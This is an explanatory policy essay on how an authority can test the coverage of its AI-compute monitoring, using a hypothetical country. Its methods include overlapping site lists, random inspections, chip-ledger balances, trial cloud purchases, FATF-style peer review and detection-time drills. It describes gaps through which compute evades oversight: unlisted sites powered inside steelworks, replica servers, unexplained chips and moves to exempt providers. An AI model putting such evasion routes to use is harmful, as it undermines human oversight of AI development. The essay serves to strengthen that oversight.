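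Several governments opened public registers of company owners in that decade but did not require proof of the information filed. The British register listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", as an owner, so a count of filings would include false entries.

An authority learns more by looking for compute that its records miss. Five tests can help, but each can mislead, so relying on only one is risky.

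### Overlapping lists of sites

Ecologists estimate how many animals live in a forest by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. An authority can do the same with data centres. It compiles two lists by different methods, for the same month and the same minimum size, and counts the sites on both:

estimated total = sites on list A × sites on list B ÷ sites on both

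In Arvenia, satellites find 60 large sites and grid connection records contain 50, with 30 on both lists. The grid records therefore contain half the sites that satellites found. If they also contain half of all sites, the total is 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100. The two lists together name 80 different sites, so about 20 are on neither. Chance alone could move the estimate of 100 by about 15 either way.

The method assumes that a site missing from one list is no more likely than any other to be missing from the other list. Suppose Arvenia has another 25 data centres inside steelworks, powered by their own gas turbines. They have no visible cooling towers and no separate grid connection, so both searches miss them and the three numbers stay the same. The formula still gives 100 when the real total is 125, and 45 sites are unlisted instead of 20. Repeating the same two searches every year would not reveal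 the error.

Differences in site size cause a milder version of the problem. If each method finds 90% of 50 large sites and 30% of 50 small ones, each list has 60 sites, 45 of them on both lists, and the estimate is only 80 sites instead of 100. Estimating the large and small sites separately gives the correct 50 of each. This matters in practice because satellites tend to miss sites below about 10 megawatts.

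Careless matching inflates the estimate. If clerks miss five of the 30 matches because the grid company lists the landlord instead of the tenant, the estimate rises to 120, and the authority searches for sites that don't exist.

The best lists to compare are ones that have gaps for different reasons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using documents from data centre suppliers, since a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips. A list of customers for liquid cooling equipment might include the steelworks.

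The authority can also test its register this way, without estimating a total. If 42 of the 60 sites found by satellite are on the register, the register covers about 70% of sites of that kind. If the register had 24 of 48 such sites (50%) a year earlier, coverage has probably improved, although sites hidden from satellites may be less likely to register.

### Inspecting a random sample

Arvenia's register lists 200 sites of all sizes. Suppose operators at five of them are using chips in a way they have not declared, and inspectors visit 30 sites drawn at random. The chance that they visit at least one of the five is:

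1 − (170/200 × 169/199 × 168/198 × 167/197 × 166/196) = 56%

Each fraction is the chance that one more of the five sites goes unvisited, given that the earlier ones did. Inspectors can visit a site and still miss an undeclared use, so the last column assumes that they recognise 70% of the undeclared uses at the sites they visit.

| Sites inspected | Chance of reaching at least one | Chance of recognising at least one |
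| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 56% | 43% |
| 60 | 84% | 69% |

*An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* explains that nuclear inspectors learn to distinguish the chance of selecting an item from the chance of identifying a fault in it. They start with the amount of material they must almost always detect, then calculate how many checks that requires. The 70% success rate is a guess, but an authority could measure its inspectors' actual rate by asking cooperative operators to hide test jobs and counting how many the inspectors find.

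Inspections of a sample of sites can find no violations even when some exist. If inspectors visit 30 of the 200 sites and find nothing, as many as 17 sites could still have undeclared uses, at 95% confidence. If inspectors recognise only 70% of cases, the number could be about 25. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's sampling standard for plant imports covers the level of detection, the confidence level and the efficacy of detection as well as the sample size. A compute authority should publish the same figures instead of announcing that it found no violations.

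Random selection matters because inspectors can't generalise from a hand-picked sample. If they visit the 30 most suspicious sites and find five violations, it doesn't follow that a sixth of all sites in the country are in violation. Statistical methods also make inspection impersonal and reduce the risk of accusing somebody on weak evidence, according to *Practical Problems in the Use of Statistical Techniques in Safeguards* (Lovett, 1974). An authority can still visit suspicious sites, as long as it reports those results separately.

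The sample can include only sites on the register, so the test doesn't cover the steelworks. *Statistics applied to safeguards* likewise describes drawing conclusions about a population of declared items. A simple random draw gives a room with 100 chips the same chance of a visit as a campus with 100,000. Inspectors should visit large sites more often and adjust for that when they calculate the national figure. They should also give little notice, since the men charged in the Super Micro case allegedly had time to fill a site with replica servers.

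### Reconciling the chip ledger

A chip ledger allows a check that doesn't start from a list of sites:

unexplained balance = chips made − chips located − chips retired − chips in transit

A single country would replace "chips made" with imports plus domestic production, minus exports. For example, the hypothetical country of Arvenia has received 1,000,000 H100s. Its authority has located 945,000, has proof that owners retired 10,000, and knows that 15,000 are on their way to a site, which leaves 30,000 unaccounted for. If those are all working in one place, they could perform 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, nearly eight times the EU's threshold for a training run.

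Nuclear inspectors calculate a similar balance for uranium and plutonium, known as material unaccounted for. They must allow for measurement error because much of the material is powder or liquid. Nuclear Engineering International gives an uncertainty of 1–10% for measurements that leave the material intact and 0.1–1% for laboratory analysis of samples. At a plant with 800 kg of plutonium, a 1% error is 8 kg, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats as roughly enough for one bomb. Chips are much easier to account for because inspectors can count them and read their serial numbers, so a shortfall of 30,000 chips would mean that the records are wrong or that someone has the missing chips.

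The balance doesn't show what caused a discrepancy. Stewart and Schneider's *Verification Sampling Techniques in a Safeguards Situation* treats a statistical discrepancy in nuclear material as a reason to investigate its causes, and leaves the search for evidence of diversion to that investigation. Arvenia's officials should first check for late entries and for buyers who sold chips without reporting the sale.

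A balance of zero can mislead too, because it doesn't include smuggled chips that an owner reports as broken. Errors can also cancel out, for example if the register counts 5,000 chips twice while another 5,000 are missing. The authority therefore still needs to spot-check the serial numbers of both retired and located chips. Percentages can also mislead. Arvenia's balance was 20,000 out of 400,000 chips last year. The unexplained share has since fallen from 5% to 3%, but the largest cluster that someone could be hiding has grown by half.

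Proving that a declaration is complete is harder than proving that it is correct. Inspectors can find every declared chip in its place and still know nothing about undeclared ones. The ledger helps only because its starting figure comes from the chip factory rather than the owner, so it misses chips from any factory that doesn't report to anyone.

Arms control offers partial remedies. IAEA inspectors check the design of nuclear facilities, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes similar checks for hidden rooms in data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes joint monitoring of the gates through which chips enter and leave, citing the START nuclear arms treaty as a precedent, and expects this to be feasible within two years. These measures limit where undeclared chips could be, but even together they cannot prove that none exist.

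### Trial purchases

The most direct way to test whether providers check their customers is to pose as a customer. Findley, Nielson and Sharman did this in *Global Shell Games* with firms that set up companies for clients. They sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms in 181 countries under the names of 21 invented consultants. Each consultant wanted to form a company confidentially and asked what documents the firm would need. International rules require firms to identify the real owner, so the correct reply was to ask for a certified copy of a passport or similar document.

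About half of the replies did not ask for certified photo identification, and about half of those asked for no identification at all. The researchers also varied the wording of the emails at random, so that any difference in the replies would result from it. The table gives results from the international sample as a share of all emails, including those that got no reply.

| Customer or message | Offered a company with no identity document | Asked for certified identification |
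| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultant from a rich country with little corruption | 8.7% | 18.9% |
| The same, mentioning the international rule | 9.0% | 16.9% |
| The same, offering extra money for confidentiality | 6.0% | 14.2% |
| Government procurement consultant from a very corrupt country | 8.9% | 15.2% |
| Consultant to Islamic charities, with a nationality that suggests a terrorism risk | 5.4% | 15.3% |

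Firms were warier of the possible terrorist but treated the likely corrupt official almost the same as the harmless consultant. Reminding firms of the rule made no significant difference, so ignorance of the rule was probably not the problem. In a separate American sample, naming the tax service as the enforcer cut offers without identification from 11.1% to 7.6%.

Firms in tax havens were also unexpectedly stricter than firms in rich countries. According to Findley and colleagues, a customer would have to approach about 25 firms in tax havens to get one offer of an untraceable company, 12 in developing countries, and fewer than eight in rich ones. Several countries that regulate these firms had near-perfect records, which suggests that customer checks can work when someone enforces them.

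Half of the international emails got no reply. Some of the firms that didn't reply might have been avoiding a suspicious customer, so the researchers sent them a harmless follow-up asking only whether they were still in business. About 91% of them didn't answer the follow-up either.

In a later experiment, the same three researchers used 12 real companies to seek accounts at 5,000 banks and through 7,000 intermediaries. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that customers' risk made "almost no difference" to banks' willingness to open accounts. About a third of the replies that asked for documents didn't say the documents had to identify the real owner, so any representative's papers might have been enough. A cloud provider makes the same mistake if it copies the passport of the employee placing an order without identifying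 the real owner of the company.

An authority could adapt the experiment to cloud providers as follows:

1. List the hyperscalers, small clouds, resellers and marketplaces that a customer could find.
2. Register several real companies. One might have staff, a website and a Dutch owner, while another is two months old, has no staff and belongs to a holding company in Shenzhen.
3. Assign one of the companies to each provider at random, and have them all request 1,000 H100s for ten weeks.
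4. Record whether the provider asks who owns the customer, checks the answer against independent evidence, and makes any report that the law requires.
5. Cancel before the rental starts.

The test must use real companies because a provider may want a signed contract before it runs its checks. The original researchers never signed anything, since signing under a false name would have been a crime. An authority would need legal permission for the test, and should use the results to improve the checks before using them to punish anyone.

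In Arvenia, 90 of 150 providers reply, and 27 of those (30%) offer the chips without asking who owns the customer. Last year, 36 of 90 did (40%). With so few replies, the ten-point drop could easily be due to chance. To detect such a drop reliably, the authority would need around 350 replies each year, which is more providers than most countries have.

The test covers only the early stages of customer identification. A provider that asks for the right document might still accept a forgery. Sales staff may also recognise a test company after the second or third attempt. Reporting the results as a percentage of providers gives a marketplace with 200 chips the same weight as a hyperscaler, so the authority should also calculate a figure weighted by capacity.

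### Peer review of states

Governments can examine one another's monitoring schemes, as they already do for money laundering through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). FATF sets international standards, and experts from several governments visit a country to assess it. They give 40 ratings for laws and institutions, from compliant to non-compliant, and another 11 for results, from high to low effectiveness. One of the 11 covers whether authorities can obtain information on who really owns a company.

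Ratings are much higher for laws than for effectiveness. After assessments of 120 jurisdictions, FATF (2022) put satisfactory performance at 76% for laws, up from 36% in 2012, and at 21% for effectiveness. On company ownership, 52% had adequate laws and 9% were effective. A new round of reviews began producing ratings in late 2025. The table counts the satisfactory ratings that FATF (2026) published up to May.

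| Country | Laws and institutions (of 40) | Results (of 11) | Effectiveness on company ownership |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Austria | 39 | 3 | High |
| Belgium | 33 | 2 | Moderate |
| Italy | 36 | 8 | Moderate |
| Latvia | 39 | 10 | High |
| Malaysia | 40 | 6 | Moderate |
| Serbia | 36 | 7 | Substantial |
| Singapore | 38 | 7 | Moderate |

Malaysia satisfied every requirement on paper but only about half of them in practice. Austria and Latvia have equally good laws but very different results. Some of that difference may come from the examiners, because FATF assessed Austria and a Council of Europe committee assessed Latvia. As a result of its ratings, Malaysia has three years to complete a list of improvements, according to FATF's *Malaysia's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025).

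Critics doubt that the ratings are independent. The University of Sussex's *Whitewashing the UK* cites an investigation that found Britain got three effectiveness ratings raised from substantial to high at the meeting that discussed its draft report. Britain also appears to have had criticisms removed before publication. Countries also prepare for the examination. In a sample of 59, nearly two-thirds had finished a risk assessment in the year before the visit, so examiners may see a system at its best.

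It is also unclear how well ratings reflect what firms do. In *Global Shell Games*, a blog post about the experiment, Sharman (2014) reports "almost no correspondence" between firms' compliance and their country's rating on the relevant FATF standard. The later comparison by Findley and colleagues used a broader index of laws and found a link they call relatively strong, but the index accounted for only 17% of the variation between countries. Both comparisons used the first experiment, which predates FATF's present effectiveness ratings. They therefore give good reason to rate results separately, but provide little evidence about whether the newer ratings are accurate.

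Even a good rating may not mean less crime. In *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money*, Halliday, Levi and Reuter (2014) found no convincing evidence that anti-money-laundering controls reduce crime, though they thought better laws might reduce certain crimes.

Reviewers could rate each of the five links between a chip and an authority twice, once for whether the law secures it and once for how well it works in practice. They should base the second rating on inspections, ledgers and trial purchases instead of interviews with officials. Publishing the draft ratings next to the final ones would expose lobbying to change them. In Arvenia, reviewers find that the law now secures all five links, up from three, but only two work well in practice, up from one.

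### Compute that moved, and runs that finished

Coverage may appear to improve in one country only because compute moved elsewhere, as bank deposits did when some tax havens began to share account information. To check, an authority has to compare the amount of compute in the places it covers with the amount in the places it doesn't, allowing for growth that would have happened anyway.

When Arvenia introduced customer checks, its cloud providers lost customers who had rented 25,000 chips. Rentals in a neighbouring country without checks rose from 20,000 chips to 60,000. If that market would have grown 2.5-fold anyway, to 50,000, the other 10,000 chips may be serving customers who left Arvenia. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed growth, and would be 16,000 chips at 2.2-fold and 4,000 at 2.8-fold. Tracing where individual customers went would give better evidence, if the neighbour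 shares its records.

Officials should look in countries with good reputations as well as bad ones. International pressure led tax havens to adopt stricter written rules than most large economies, and firms in tax havens were also more careful in the trial purchases. Compute could similarly move to a trusted country whose rules have a gap, or stay in Arvenia but move to providers just small enough to be exempt.

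The second check is whether the authority would notice a training run before it ends. The slowest case is a run that starts on the first day of a reporting period:

time to detection = reporting period + time to file + time to analyse + time to obtain an order

With monthly reports, Arvenia's authority needs 69 days (30 + 15 + 10 + 14) to stop a training run, down from 129 when reports were quarterly. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 38,000 H100s takes 90 days, so the authority could now stop it three weeks before it finished. On 100,000 H100s, the same run takes 34 days and would finish five weeks before the order to stop it arrived.

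Catching the faster run would require near-continuous monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have states accept continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared clusters. If inspectors could not be sufficiently sure that the chips were not being used for prohibited work, the owner would have to switch them off. The draft cites the IAEA's growing use of round-the-clock surveillance as a precedent. Continuous verification would remove most of the delay at declared clusters but would not reduce it elsewhere.

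An authority should use drills to measure how quickly it notices training runs, rather than averaging its solved cases, because that average leaves out every run it never noticed. In a drill, a cooperating developer starts a run without telling the analysts, and the authority counts the days until one of them asks about it.

### A scorecard for Arvenia

| Measure | Last year | This year | Has coverage improved? |
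| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports filed | 1,200 | 3,000 | No evidence: the number of chips grew just as fast |
| Sites found by satellite that are on the register | 24 of 48 (50%) | 42 of 60 (70%) | Probably |
| Large sites on neither the satellite nor the grid list | About 16 of 80 | About 20 of 100 | No: the share is the same, and hidden sites could add to both |
| Undeclared uses found by random inspection | 0 in 30 visits | 2 in 60 visits | Cannot tell: inspectors made twice as many visits |
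| Unexplained chips | 20,000 of 400,000 (5%) | 30,000 of 1,000,000 (3%) | By share, yes; by the largest possible hidden cluster, no |
| Providers that offered chips without asking about ownership | 36 of 90 replies (40%) | 27 of 90 replies (30%) | Cannot tell: the difference could be chance |
| Links secured in law, and working in practice | 3 and 1 | 5 and 2 | A little |
| Chips that may have moved to the neighbouring country | Not measured | 4,000–16,000 of 25,000 | Some of the apparent gain may be displacement |
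| Slowest time to detection | 129 days | 69 days | Yes for 90-day runs, no for 34-day runs |

In Arvenia, the fuller register and faster detection are better evidence of progress than the 150% rise in reports or the fact that the law now secures every link. The most urgent problem is the 30,000 unexplained chips. If they are all in one place, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 115 days, and monthly reports would not reveal it if the owner files none. The authority should start by asking the chips' last recorded buyers to produce them.
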